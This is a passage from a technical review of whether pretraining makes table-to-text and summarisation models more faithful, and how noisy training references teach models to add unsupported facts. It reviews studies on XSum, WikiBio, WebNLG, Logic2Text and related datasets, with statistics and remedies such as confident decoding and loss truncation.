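Here $r$ measures how much more probable a text is under the new model $p_\theta$ than under the fine-tuned one. The loss falls when $r$ is larger for the reference than for the unfaithful text. The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $\beta$ controls how sensitive the loss is to this difference. Unlike TableGPT's losses or the copy penalty, this loss gives the model examples of unsupported statements to avoid.

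Mixing worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6. With too little mixing, the two texts are so alike that training lowers the probability of both, and the model starts to repeat itself. With too much, they are so easy to tell apart that the model learns almost nothing.

On 125 ToTTo tables, human judges found this method's output more faithful than that of ordinary fine-tuning in 40.0% of cases, less faithful in 15.2%, and tied in the rest. The judges had to count added facts as faults even when they were true, a stricter rule than earlier ToTTo annotators applied. Two other methods left training unchanged and only lowered the probability of words that the model would also choose without the table. These made hardly any difference. When GPT-4 compared their ToTTo output with that of ordinary fine-tuning, it rated more than 93% of the pairs as ties.

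Duong and colleagues used full datasets, so the method's value with 50 examples is unknown. The method also depends on good references. With WikiBio's references, the model would learn to prefer sentences that mention the Bonanno family, whatever the infobox contains.

When few examples are available, newer studies mostly prompt a large model or use one to generate training data. *Towards More Effective Table-to-Text Generation* (2024) assesses open models that learn from examples in the prompt and evaluate their own output. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* trains on a larger model's outputs, which serve the same purpose as the Wikidata graphs did for KGPT. Neither this approach nor Duong and colleagues' method needs a slot memory or a special graph encoder. Some studies, such as *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, still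 use T5 as a baseline.

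## On full-sized datasets, are pretrained models more faithful?

Pretraining should matter less when the dataset is large enough for a model to learn grammar from it alone. Between 2019 and 2022, several teams trained models on full datasets, with and without pretraining, and had people check the output. The best-known results conflict. On news summaries, a model that started from BERT was somewhat more faithful than the same model started from random weights. On WikiBio, a BERT-based model was less faithful than an older network that could copy words from the infobox.

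### News summaries with and without BERT

Maynez and colleagues trained their two Transformers on XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which each reference is the one-sentence introduction that a journalist wrote for the article. The training set has about 204,000 pairs. For 500 test articles, three trained annotators marked every group of words that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one word in common. The annotators also checked the references and the output of two older networks without pretraining:

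| Text | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either type | Faithful or factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with copying | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| Transformer from random weights | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| Transformer from BERT | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| References | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |

The last column combines the faithful summaries with the hallucinated ones that annotators judged true after looking them up in Wikipedia or Google.

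One test article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The Transformer with random starting weights named the wrong candidate, Sadiq Khan, and called him a former mayor. The one initialized from BERT correctly generated "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election".

This is the cleanest comparison on a full-sized dataset because the two Transformers have the same architecture and training data. The gain in faithfulness is small, and the statistical support for it is weak. Maynez and colleagues found no significant difference at the 1% level in either intrinsic or extrinsic errors, and they did not test the combined rate. If the two sets of 500 summaries were independent samples, the 6.2-point gap in the combined rate would have a standard error of about 2.7 points and a p-value of about 0.02, which is suggestive but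 not significant at the 1% level.

The evidence for a gain in factuality is stronger. The differences in the last column were not significant among the three models without pretraining, which implies that the BERT model's lead over each of them was significant. Of its 9.4-point lead over the matched Transformer, 6.2 points come from faithful summaries and 3.2 from unfaithful summaries that happened to be true. Only the 6.2 points count as a gain in faithfulness. Even in the BERT model's output, about nine in ten hallucinated summaries were not judged true.

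More than three quarters of the references, which journalists wrote and the BERT model learned from, also contained something missing from the article. The model hallucinated slightly less often than the journalists did, but its intrinsic errors were more than twice as common as theirs. Divergent references can explain why a model adds information, but they don't explain well why it misstates what the article does contain.

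The recurrent network with copying was at 75.3%, close to the BERT model, despite having no pretraining. It had slightly fewer summaries with extrinsic errors, but its errors were longer. Annotators marked 12,075 words as extrinsic in its summaries and 9,302 in the BERT model's. Counting the summaries with at least one error doesn't show this difference.

Maynez and colleagues also fine-tuned a GPT model on XSum but left it out of the human study because its automatic scores were poor. On ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference, GPT scored 21.8, compared with 32.3 for the Transformer trained from scratch. The conclusion that pretrained models are more faithful therefore rests on a single pretrained model. GPT was not necessarily less faithful, since ROUGE-1 had a correlation of only 0.20 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness. In the Goldsmith example,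 GPT correctly added that the election was in 2016, which the article did not mention, but it called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and had him seeking the Labour nomination.

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) found a similar pattern in a separate annotation, reported in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. Crowd workers checked summaries that the same four types of model generated for 250 XSum articles. They found errors in 83% of the BERT model's summaries, about 10 percentage points fewer than for the models without pretraining. More than 96% of the copying network's summaries had errors.

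The copying network did far better on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, where summaries are longer and stay closer to the wording of the article. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 26% of its summaries of these articles, compared with 23% for BERTSum and 27% for BART, which are both pretrained. A recurrent network without the copy mechanism had errors in 74%. Copying can therefore improve accuracy as much as pretraining does when a good summary can consist largely of words from the article.

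### The copying network on WikiBio

A sentence about an infobox also consists largely of words from the input, so one would expect copying to do well there. Tian and colleagues compared several models trained on WikiBio. The pretrained one, BERT-to-BERT, was a Transformer with both halves started from BERT. The pointer-generator was a recurrent network with a copy mechanism, and the structure-aware model was another recurrent network, designed to keep track of which field each value belongs to. Annotators judged 500 outputs from each:

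| Model | Average length in words | Table cells covered | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-to-BERT | 21.0 | 40.6% | 75.0% |
| Structure-aware model | 23.1 | 40.6% | 66.4% |
| Pointer-generator | 19.1 | 39.4% | 79.6% |
| Pointer-generator, confident decoding | 17.0 | 37.8% | 86.8% |

This result is too weak to show that pretraining makes hallucination worse, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. With 500 outputs per model, the pointer-generator's lead of 4.6 points over BERT-to-BERT has a p-value of about 0.08. BERT-to-BERT's lead over the structure-aware model is larger, at 8.6 points, and much less likely to be due to chance. Anyone who had used only the structure-aware model as a baseline, which was then the best published system on WikiBio by BLEU, would have concluded that pretraining helps.

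Length explains part of the pointer-generator's lead as well. One unsupported detail makes a sentence unfaithful, and BERT-to-BERT's sentences were about two words longer. If every word carried the same independent risk of error, shortening its sentences to the pointer-generator's length would raise its rate to

$$0.750^{\,19.1/21.0} \approx 0.770$$

and the gap would shrink from 4.6 points to 2.6. The assumption is crude, because errors tend to cluster in the occupation at the end of the sentence, but it gives an idea of the size of the effect.

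The comparison also does not isolate pretraining. Tian and colleagues did not train the BERT-to-BERT architecture from random weights, so its rate without pretraining is unknown. Their BERT was the multilingual version, which divides its capacity among many languages. The pointer-generator also had some pretraining, since it started with GloVe word embeddings learned from general text. On the other hand, the annotators accepted details found only in the reference, which favours a model pretrained on Wikipedia.

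Yin and Wan (2022), in *How Do Seq2Seq Models Perform on End-to-End Data-to-Text Generation?*, got the opposite result on the same dataset. They compared a Transformer with and without a copy mechanism, both trained from scratch, with fine-tuned versions of T5 and BART. Annotators marked each error in the output for 80 infoboxes and rated it minor, major or critical. The score for error type $t$ is

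$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{e} \alpha_e L_e}{\text{total words}}$$

where $L_e$ is the length of error $e$ in words and $\alpha_e$ is 1, 3 or 7 depending on its severity. If a 20-word sentence contains a two-word invented occupation, and the annotator rates it major, the error adds $2 \times 3 / 20$, or 30%, to that sentence's score. These are the scores on WikiBio:

| Model | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Omission |
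|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.5% | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| Transformer with copying | 3.5% | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| T5-small | 1.2% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| T5-base | 1.3% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| BART-base | 1.2% | 2.7% | 9.6% |

The pretrained models scored about a third as high as the copying Transformer on extrinsic errors and about the same on intrinsic ones. If a fluent decoder mainly filled gaps in the table, the pretrained models should have scored higher on extrinsic errors. BART may have avoided some of these errors by leaving more out, but T5-base made fewer extrinsic errors and fewer omissions than the copying Transformer. However, with only 80 outputs and a sevenfold weight on critical errors, a few bad sentences could shift the scores a good deal, and Yin and Wan published no significance tests.

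### Training on the supported words

The largest gain in Tian and colleagues' experiment came from neither BERT nor copying. Confident decoding, their own method, raised the pointer-generator from 79.6% to 86.8%, which was significantly better than every baseline. It gives each word of a reference a confidence score:

$$C_t = A_t + (1 - A_t)\,P_B(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

$A_t$ is the measure described earlier of how much a word depends on the table. In the pointer-generator, the probability of copying the word counts fully towards $A_t$. $P_B$ is the word's probability under a second, smaller language model that learns only stock wording. When an earlier word in the sentence came from the table, this model receives mostly a placeholder instead of the word, so it cannot learn, for example, that people named Walter are pilots.

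A word can therefore have a high score either because it comes from the table or because it belongs to the standard template. Suppose "born" and "attorney" both have an $A_t$ of 0.3. If $P_B$ is 0.95 for "born" and 0.05 for "attorney", their confidence scores are $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.95 = 0.965$ and $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.335$.

During training, the algorithm repeatedly samples shortened versions of each reference and trains the network on those. It keeps a word with probability

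$$Q_t = \frac{C_t^{\,\rho}}{C_t^{\,\rho} + \gamma}$$

The parameters $\rho$ and $\gamma$ start at 0 and 1, so at first every word has an even chance of staying. Training adjusts them, and on WikiBio $\rho$ settled at about 3.4. At that value, the odds of keeping "born" in the example are about 36 times the odds of keeping "attorney". In effect, the network trains on references with most of the unsupported words removed. When it generates text, the method also multiplies each word's probability by $C_t$ raised to a power of about 0.65, which favours high-confidence words.

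Most of the improvement came from the shortened references. The ordinary pointer-generator had a PARENT precision of 77.6. Reweighting the probabilities alone raised it to 78.3. The full method reached 79.5, and still scored 79.5 without the reweighting.

The infobox for the Australian footballer Rohan Robertson did not list his club. The ordinary pointer-generator wrote that he played for Carlton, but he had played for North Melbourne. With confident decoding, the same network named only the league. Confident decoding can also cut a sentence short. Its sentence about Constant Vanden Stock, the Belgian whom a baseline had wrongly called a figure skater, ends at "was a".

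Such sentences are shorter and cover fewer cells, which makes faithfulness easier, but length explains little of the gain. By the same rough adjustment as before, the method would still reach about 85% at the ordinary pointer-generator's length. Tian and colleagues also tuned a version with a Transformer encoder to write longer sentences. It averaged 21.4 words and covered 40.2% of cells, almost the same as BERT-to-BERT, and 80.8% of its output was faithful, compared with 75.0% for BERT-to-BERT. However, it was less fluent. Annotators rated 85.4% of its sentences fully fluent, compared with 97.6% of BERT-to-BERT's.

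Changing what the network learned from the references improved faithfulness by 7.2 points, more than the gap in either direction between BERT-to-BERT and the pointer-generator. The experiment did not include confident decoding on BERT-to-BERT, whose decoder has a different structure.

### Cleaner references, harder sentences

The noisy references in WikiBio and XSum could hide a benefit of pretraining. Two datasets from overlapping teams have cleaner references but require more reasoning. *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of them, LogicNLG, which has 28,450 training sentences about Wikipedia tables. People wrote each sentence so that it follows from its table through comparison, counting or arithmetic. For example, if a medal table gives Canada three golds and Mexico two, a suitable sentence is "Canada won one more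 gold than Mexico."

The pretrained models scored higher on two automatic tests. In the first, a program translated each generated sentence into a formal query and ran it on the table. By this test, 38–39% of sentences were true for four networks trained from scratch, and 42–45% for GPT-2 and BERT with ordinary fine-tuning. In the second, a classifier judged whether the table supported the sentence. It accepted about 57% of sentences from the networks trained from scratch and 68–75% from the pretrained models. But on sentences whose truth was known, the program was right only 60% of the time and the classifier 65%, so neither test can reliably measure how often the models make errors.

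Human judges were less impressed. Graduate students sorted samples of 200 sentences into nonsense, wrong, partly correct and correct. Pretraining greatly reduced the nonsense, but only slightly more than 20% of the best model's sentences were correct. Many of its errors were fluent sentences with false logic, so pretraining had fixed fluency but left much of the problem of grounding sentences in the table. The pretrained models may also have had an unfair advantage, because Chen and colleagues gave them only the columns that the reference mentioned, as whole tables were too long, and describe no such step for the other networks.

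The second dataset removes the need to decide what to write. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Logic2Text*, paired each of 10,753 descriptions with a logical form that expresses its meaning. One logical form states that four members of the oil cartel OPEC are African, and the model has to express this in English. With 8,566 training examples, they compared GPT-2 with a Transformer that had a copy mechanism but no pretraining:

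| Text | Supported by the table | Same meaning as the logical form |
|---|---|---|
| References | 98.1% | 92.0% |
| GPT-2 | 82.4% | 73.0% |
| Transformer with copying | 65.1% | 43.0% |

Crowd workers judged 500 sentences from each source for the first column, and two graduate students judged 200 for the second. The pretrained model's lead of 17.3 points in the first column is far too large to be chance, and here the copy mechanism did not make up for the lack of pretraining. The two models differ in more than pretraining, so some of the lead may come from GPT-2's architecture.

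The second column shows errors that a check against the table alone would miss, where a sentence is true of the table but isn't the statement the system was asked to express. GPT-2 did 30 points better on this test. Its ability to interpret the input is a more natural explanation for that than its ability to write fluently.

A copy mechanism still helped networks without pretraining, raising a recurrent network's BLEU from 12.5 to 24.0. GPT-2 scored 31.4 without one, and 24.6 with only 1,000 examples, so on this measure pretraining helped about as much as a copy mechanism and seven thousand more examples.

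The two datasets also suggest that specifying clearly what to say can matter more than pretraining. The best LogicNLG model was another GPT-2, and about 20% of its sentences were correct, compared with 82.4% on Logic2Text, where the input included the logical form. The tasks are not identical, but the difference is several times the gain that pretraining brought on Logic2Text.

### T5 in unfamiliar domains

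Pretraining had its clearest benefit on full-sized data when the test inputs were unlike the training inputs. Kale and Rastogi (2020), in *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks*, fine-tuned T5 on ToTTo and on WebNLG, in which the input is a small graph of facts. WebNLG has 18,100 training examples, and half of its test covers domains that do not appear in them, with about a hundred new relations. They compared T5-large with DualEnc, then the best system, which plans the order of the facts with one network and writes the text with another that can copy. Three raters judged whether each of 500 outputs conveyed the same information as the references:

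| Test domains | DualEnc | T5-large |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 89.2% | 92.0% |
| New | 66.0% | 90.0% |

With 250 outputs in each half, the 2.8-point difference on familiar domains could easily be due to chance, but the 24-point difference on new domains could not. BLEU also rose much more on new domains (16.1 points) than on familiar ones (0.5 points).

Kale and Rastogi's examples suggest that DualEnc went wrong when it had to express relations missing from its training data, which T5 could express by drawing on general text. Given 16 March 2013 as the date of a ship's christening, DualEnc wrote that the ship "was inaugurated" on that day. Given a singer's genre, it wrote "Andra singer is rhythm and blues". The raters' measure also penalized omissions and compared outputs with references instead of the graphs, so it does not show how often either model invented facts.

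The models' ToTTo outputs had only automatic scores. T5-3B, with 3 billion weights, had a PARENT score of 58.4, compared with 52.6 for BERT-to-BERT and 51.6 for a pointer-generator. On tables from outside the training domains, the scores were 54.2, 46.7 and 45.2. T5's lead over the pointer-generator grew from 6.8 points overall to 9.0 on these unfamiliar tables, while BERT-to-BERT's lead was 1.0 overall and 1.5 on the unfamiliar tables. Some of T5's PARENT score may come from details it remembered from pretraining.

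Yin and Wan's human evaluation supports the direction of this result. On ToTTo, the copying Transformer scored 9.1% for extrinsic errors and 13.5% for intrinsic errors, while the pretrained models scored at most 1.9% and 5.4%. On E2E, the copying Transformer had an overall quality score of 87.0 out of 100, slightly above T5-small's 86.0. Pretraining helped much more on ToTTo even though it is the larger dataset. ToTTo also covers far more topics, so the breadth of the domain can matter more than the number of examples.

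### Why the results disagree

When the opponent is a network with a copy mechanism, the human judgements line up like this:

| Test | Training examples | Copying network | Pretrained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio (Tian and colleagues) | 583,000 | 79.6% | 75.0% | −4.6 |
| XSum | 204,000 | 24.7% | 26.9% | +2.2 |
| WebNLG, familiar domains | 18,100 | 89.2% | 92.0% | +2.8 |
| WebNLG, new domains | 18,100 | 66.0% | 90.0% | +24.0 |
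| Logic2Text | 8,566 | 65.1% | 82.4% | +17.3 |

The percentages are the shares of outputs that judges accepted. Each study had its own standard, so only the differences are comparable, and only roughly. Dataset size cannot fully explain these differences, because the difference on WebNLG went from 2.8 to 24 points with the same training set. Familiarity with the test inputs is a better explanation. A network trained on half a million biographies has seen most of the fields that will occur in a test infobox and can copy the names and dates, so pretraining adds little except fluency.

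This also largely reconciles the results of Maynez and colleagues with those of Tian and colleagues. On XSum, the BERT model led the same architecture without pretraining by 6.2 points, but led the copying network by only 2.2. Tian and colleagues had no matched architecture, so they could make only the less favourable comparison. Neither the small lead on XSum nor the small deficit on WikiBio is clearly different from zero.

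The kind of pretraining probably matters too, and it may explain why Yin and Wan's result on WikiBio differs from Tian and colleagues'. BERT was pretrained to fill in missing words and has no separate decoder. When Maynez and colleagues turned it into a summariser, the attention that connects the decoder to the input, which keeps the output faithful to the source, had to start from random weights. In T5 and BART this attention was already trained, because both were pretrained to generate text from a damaged input. On ToTTo's development set, T5-small had a PARENT score of 55.9 and BERT-to-BERT 52.6, although T5-small has less than a third as many weights. No experiment here varied only this connection, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

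The released version of T5 was also trained on labeled examples of translation, summarisation and question answering, which might have taught it to stick to its input. In early experiments, Kale and Rastogi found no difference when they used versions trained without those tasks. In Kale and Roy's Czech experiment, by contrast, pretraining on translation worked far better than pretraining on restoring plain text, but the output there was in a different language from the data.

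### Since 2025

Newer studies tend to assume pretraining rather than test its effect. Duong and colleagues (2025) and *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) used only pretrained models, so they neither confirm nor overturn the older comparisons. They show that much larger-scale pretraining has not eliminated unfaithful output. Duong and colleagues still describe it as common after standard fine-tuning, although they caution that WebNLG and E2E are fairly simple tasks and that they tested only models with about 7 billion weights.

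The 2026 study builds on 2024 tests by Kasner and Dušek, in which 76–86% of the texts from open models of that size had at least one error. The models were not fine-tuned on the task, and the inputs were much harder than an infobox. For example, a weather forecast had to summarise about 3,300 tokens (words or parts of words) of measurements. Longer texts also have more chances to contain an error, so these rates are not comparable with the 25% for BERT-to-BERT on WikiBio.

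The same study found that the choice of fine-tuning data still matters for a model with 32 billion weights. It fine-tuned Qwen3-32B separately on three datasets and tested each version in other domains. WebNLG, whose references people wrote to match the facts, gave the best balance of accuracy and coverage. E2E, which is clean but limited to restaurants, led to about as many errors as WebNLG in some of the simpler domains but much lower coverage. A dataset of automatically matched Wikipedia sentences, which the study expected to be noisy, did worse than WebNLG on both measures in most domains.

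## If the training references contain unsupported facts, does a pretrained model learn to invent them?

Pretrained models learn to add unsupported facts when their references contain them, because fine-tuning rewards a model for matching its references whether or not it was pretrained. Pretraining may affect how quickly a model learns to do this, and it seems to make some remedies work better. But in the one experiment that allows a direct comparison, treating the noise in the references improved faithfulness more than pretraining did.

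### What the training loss rewards

Suppose that some infoboxes have no occupation field, and that a fraction $r$ of their references state an occupation anyway. Let $p$ be the probability that the model states one. Ignoring which occupation it names, the average loss from this choice is

$$L(p) = -r \log p - (1 - r) \log (1 - p)$$

which is lowest when $p = r$. Take $r = 0.62$, the share of WikiBio references that diverge from their tables. The loss is then 0.66 at $p = 0.62$ and 2.86 at $p = 0.01$. A model that almost never adds an occupation, as a faithful model should, has more than four times the loss of a model that adds one as often as the references do.

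This minimum depends only on the references, so it is the same for a pretrained model and one trained from scratch. Pretraining changes where training starts and how fast it approaches the minimum. It may also help the model guess which occupation the reference names, in which case training rewards adding an occupation even more.

How the system picks words also affects how often the addition appears, so the output can be noisier or cleaner than the references. If the system always takes the most probable option, an addition found in 62% of the references will appear in every output, and one found in 38% will never appear.

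### Copying the noise or amplifying it

In conversation, pretrained models can be noisier than the people they learn from. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) examined this in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, using three collections of conversations in which the speakers had a passage of background knowledge to draw on. Two linguists checked 200 human replies from each collection and 200 replies from each fine-tuned model. They counted a reply as hallucinated if the passage did not fully support it, even if it was true:

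| Replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA, based on BART | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL, GPT-2 with control tokens | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-2 hallucinated 15 to 19 percentage points more often than people did, too large a difference to be chance. For DoHA, only the 14-point difference on TopicalChat is clearly more than chance. CTRL is the same GPT-2 with extra input tokens that steer it towards objective statements drawn from the passage. On Wizard of Wikipedia, it hallucinated less than half as often as plain GPT-2, but 42% of its replies were accurate and unhelpful, often because they copied large parts of the passage.

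All three models were pretrained, so the study doesn't show whether a model trained from scratch would amplify the noise less. Dziri and colleagues suggest several causes of the amplification, including the training loss, the method of picking words and biases learned from internet text, but did not test them separately. They had the models pick each word from only the most probable options, up to a combined probability of 0.6, which favours any addition that most references share.

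The kind of noise probably matters too. More than half of the hallucinated human replies expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences, and GPT-2 mostly amplified these. They often come in stock phrases that fit almost any conversation, but there is less room for them in a text generated from an infobox. There was no sign of amplification on WikiBio, where BERT-to-BERT's sentences were unfaithful much less often than the references diverged, although Tian and colleagues' annotators applied a more lenient rule.

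Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) provide the closest comparison on tables in *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View*. They trained three models on WikiPerson, which has about 250,000 training pairs of tables about people and Wikipedia descriptions, each about four sentences long. A program found the names, places, dates and similar items in each text and counted those that matched nothing in the table:

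| Text | Unsupported items per 100 words | Average length in words | Table entries covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training references | 9.6 | 88.3 | 99.3% |
| Pointer-generator | 9.1 | 59.1 | 88.6% |
| Transformer from scratch | 9.3 | 63.4 | 89.7% |
| BART | 9.9 | 81.6 | 98.3% |

All three models reproduced the noise almost exactly. BART also came closest to the references in length and coverage, so its descriptions contained about eight unsupported items each, compared with five or six for the other models. Pretraining seems to have made the model better at imitating the references, including their unsupported facts. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since BART had 12 layers and the Transformer had three. The program also misses errors that involve no name, place or date.

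In one example, BART wrote that the American politician Tom J. Murray was buried in Oakwood Cemetery. The table did not include a burial place, and Murray was buried in Hollywood Cemetery. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that BART had learned from the noisy references to make such additions and was not recalling facts from pretraining. A single example is weak evidence, but a model that had learned only that biographies often end with a burial place would make the same mistake.

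### Adding noise on purpose

The studies above compare models on data that were already noisy. In *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) added noise to clean data. They started with Autochart, a dataset whose chart summaries contain only facts supported by the charts. They had GPT-2 write a sentence to follow part of each summary, then inserted that sentence at a random place in the summary. They fine-tuned T5 separately on the original and noisy versions. In 50 outputs from each model, they found no hallucinations after training on the original summaries and 27 extrinsic hallucinations after training on the noisy ones.

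Since only the references differed, this comparison is the clearest evidence that noise causes a pretrained model to hallucinate. The noise also caused repetition, which appeared in 43 of the 50 outputs.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also fine-tuned T5 on a real dataset with only 5,703 training examples. In a sample of 50 references, 20 contained information missing from the chart. T5 made extrinsic errors in 18 of 50 outputs, close to the rate in the references, and made no intrinsic errors. An earlier Transformer trained on the same dataset made extrinsic errors in 13 of 50 outputs and intrinsic errors in 22.

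These counts fit the idea that pretraining helps a model report its input accurately but doesn't stop it from learning to add unsupported facts as the references do. However, T5 also received the chart's title, which the earlier Transformer did not. Adding the title lowered T5's automatic contradiction score from 67.8 to 23.5, so much of the drop in intrinsic errors could come from the title.

### When a model learns the additions

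Even if pretraining doesn't move the minimum of the loss, a model might not reach it. Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* by fine-tuning BART and PEGASUS, another pretrained summariser, on XSum's noisy news summaries. At ten points during training, they generated summaries of 800 articles and used a classifier to estimate how many of the summaries contained errors.

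On XSum, the error rate gradually rose during training, although the researchers had expected it to fall. Both models copied heavily from the articles at first and learned the unsupported details in the references later. For example, one reference was about a suspicious package at a politician's office. BART soon gave a high probability to "package", which the article supported, while its probability for the unsupported word "Party" rose later.

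The delay resembles BERT's slow memorisation of random wrong labels, and it suggests stopping training early. But stopping early can also lower ROUGE-1, which for BART rose from 41.9 after a tenth of the training to 44.7 at the end. Some of that gain may have come from matching the unsupported words in the references, but probably not all of it.

Goyal and colleagues found a more selective method. After 5,000 ordinary training steps, they continued with the loss

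$$L = \sum_j m_j\, \ell_j, \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \ell_j < q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on word $j$ and $q$ is the median loss over the most recent 10,000 words. The model therefore learned only from the half of the words that it found easier to predict. This lowered the estimated error rate without making the summaries copy more. Ignoring whole summaries with a high average loss did not help, probably because a 20-word summary may have only three or four wrong words, which an average hides.

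One article called a rugby player only "Lam", but the reference called him Jack Lam and said he had signed a two-year contract with "the Championship club until 2018". The method ignored "Jack", "Championship" and "until 2018". It also ignored "two" but kept "year", because "year" is easy to predict after "two". The method can therefore miss the predictable parts of an unsupported phrase. For the same reason, it might not remove common additions to infoboxes, such as "American footballer".

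Neither model was compared with a version trained from scratch, so it is unclear whether pretraining causes the delay. Pretraining evidently does not prevent a model from eventually learning to invent facts. *FactPEGASUS* (2022) describes ordinary fine-tuning as teaching a model the hallucinations in its dataset and making it forget factual behaviour learned in pretraining. The system it proposes uses pretraining that favours factually consistent summaries, but still removes hallucinations from the references during fine-tuning.

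A small dataset gives a model less time to learn to add unsupported facts, but this helps only slightly. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BART on 100 examples from WikiPerson, its output had 7.7 unsupported items per 100 words. The rate was 8.5 with 500 examples, 8.9 with 2,500 and 9.9 with the full dataset, so 100 noisy references were enough to produce about four fifths of the full-dataset rate. Some of the errors with 100 examples may reflect too little training, since BART also left out 23% of the table entries.

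### Facts that are new to the model

An unsupported fact in a reference may also be one that the model didn't learn in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of training on such facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from memory. Before fine-tuning Google's PaLM 2-S, they asked it each question with ten different prompts, sampled many answers, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts.

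The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown facts from the dataset made almost no difference. If it continued for 50 passes, they did serious damage. A linear equation described the pattern well, explaining 86% of the variation in accuracy:

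$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of examples in the dataset, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer. Learning unknown examples equal to a tenth of the dataset lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of questions that were not in the fine-tuning data. In the worst case, the model was fine-tuned only on unknown facts. When training stopped early, it correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had known best before fine-tuning, but after 50 passes it answered only 55.8% of them.

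This is probably because the model learns to give answers that aren't based on what it knows. A table-to-text model can learn something similar, but its output should be based on the table rather than its memory. When a reference states a fact that is new to the model, the model can still learn to copy it if it appears in the table. But if the model knows the fact and the table lacks it, as may happen with a famous person's occupation, training on that reference teaches the model to add things from memory.

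Gekhman and colleagues' filter would not work directly on tables, because removing facts unknown to the model could discard faithful references about obscure people and keep unfaithful ones about famous people. A filter for tables has to compare each reference with its table. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only one model, and they say that filtering needs testing on longer texts.

Another of their remedies, replacing the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know", carries over better. When half of the examples were unknown, the model trained this way answered only 56–59% of the test questions, but it got 61.8% of those right whether or not training stopped early. With the original answers, its accuracy over all the questions fell from 43.0% to 38.8% as training continued. For a table that doesn't list an occupation, the equivalent of "I don't know" is a reference that stops at "an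 American", much like the edited references in ToTTo.

### Follow-ups from 2025

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the effect of fine-tuning on unknown facts depends on how those facts are distributed. They invented people with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university, and taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model about some of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about these attributes. When all the questions on one attribute were about unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people it knew. The same number of unfamiliar people reduced accuracy much less when the questions on that attribute also included familiar people.

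As the share of unfamiliar people grew, the model also attended less to the name in the question. Ending the training with examples about familiar people, which made up 20% of the data, restored much of this attention and brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on familiar people.

The closest parallel in table-to-text data is an attribute that the references often state but the tables never contain. If the parallel holds, adding some tables that contain the attribute might keep the model using the table for that attribute. This is a guess, because Dang and colleagues tested only questions and reasoning problems. They also found that errors spread mainly between tasks with similar wording, whether or not their meanings were similar. That could be a problem for biographies, which nearly all begin the same way.

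In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers from scratch on invented biographies. The models first learned how common each attribute value was. They learned facts about particular people only after a long plateau, and then began to make confident wrong predictions about people they had never encountered. Fine-tuning on new people quickly corrupted the facts the models had already stored.

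This order helps explain how a model can learn to invent facts without memorising the references. A model that has learned that biographies state a university, and which universities are common, can produce a plausible false one. The order also qualifies the advice to stop training early, because doing so may prevent a model from memorising particular additions but not from learning to make additions in general.

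### Cleaning the data

The most obvious fix for noisy references is to remove the noise. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues scored each sentence of their reference chart summaries against the chart's data, using a version of BART trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and deleted sentences that scored below a threshold. The filter handled only 69 of 100 summaries correctly, but the number of T5 outputs with hallucinations still fell from 18 in 50 to 4 in 50 after filtering.

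In a larger evaluation, 25 participants judged that 17% of summaries contained outside information, down from 38%, and that 76% had correct values, up from 56%. Informativeness ratings fell from 3.80 to 3.60 out of 5, but the difference was not significant. The summaries became shorter, and 28% were only one sentence long.

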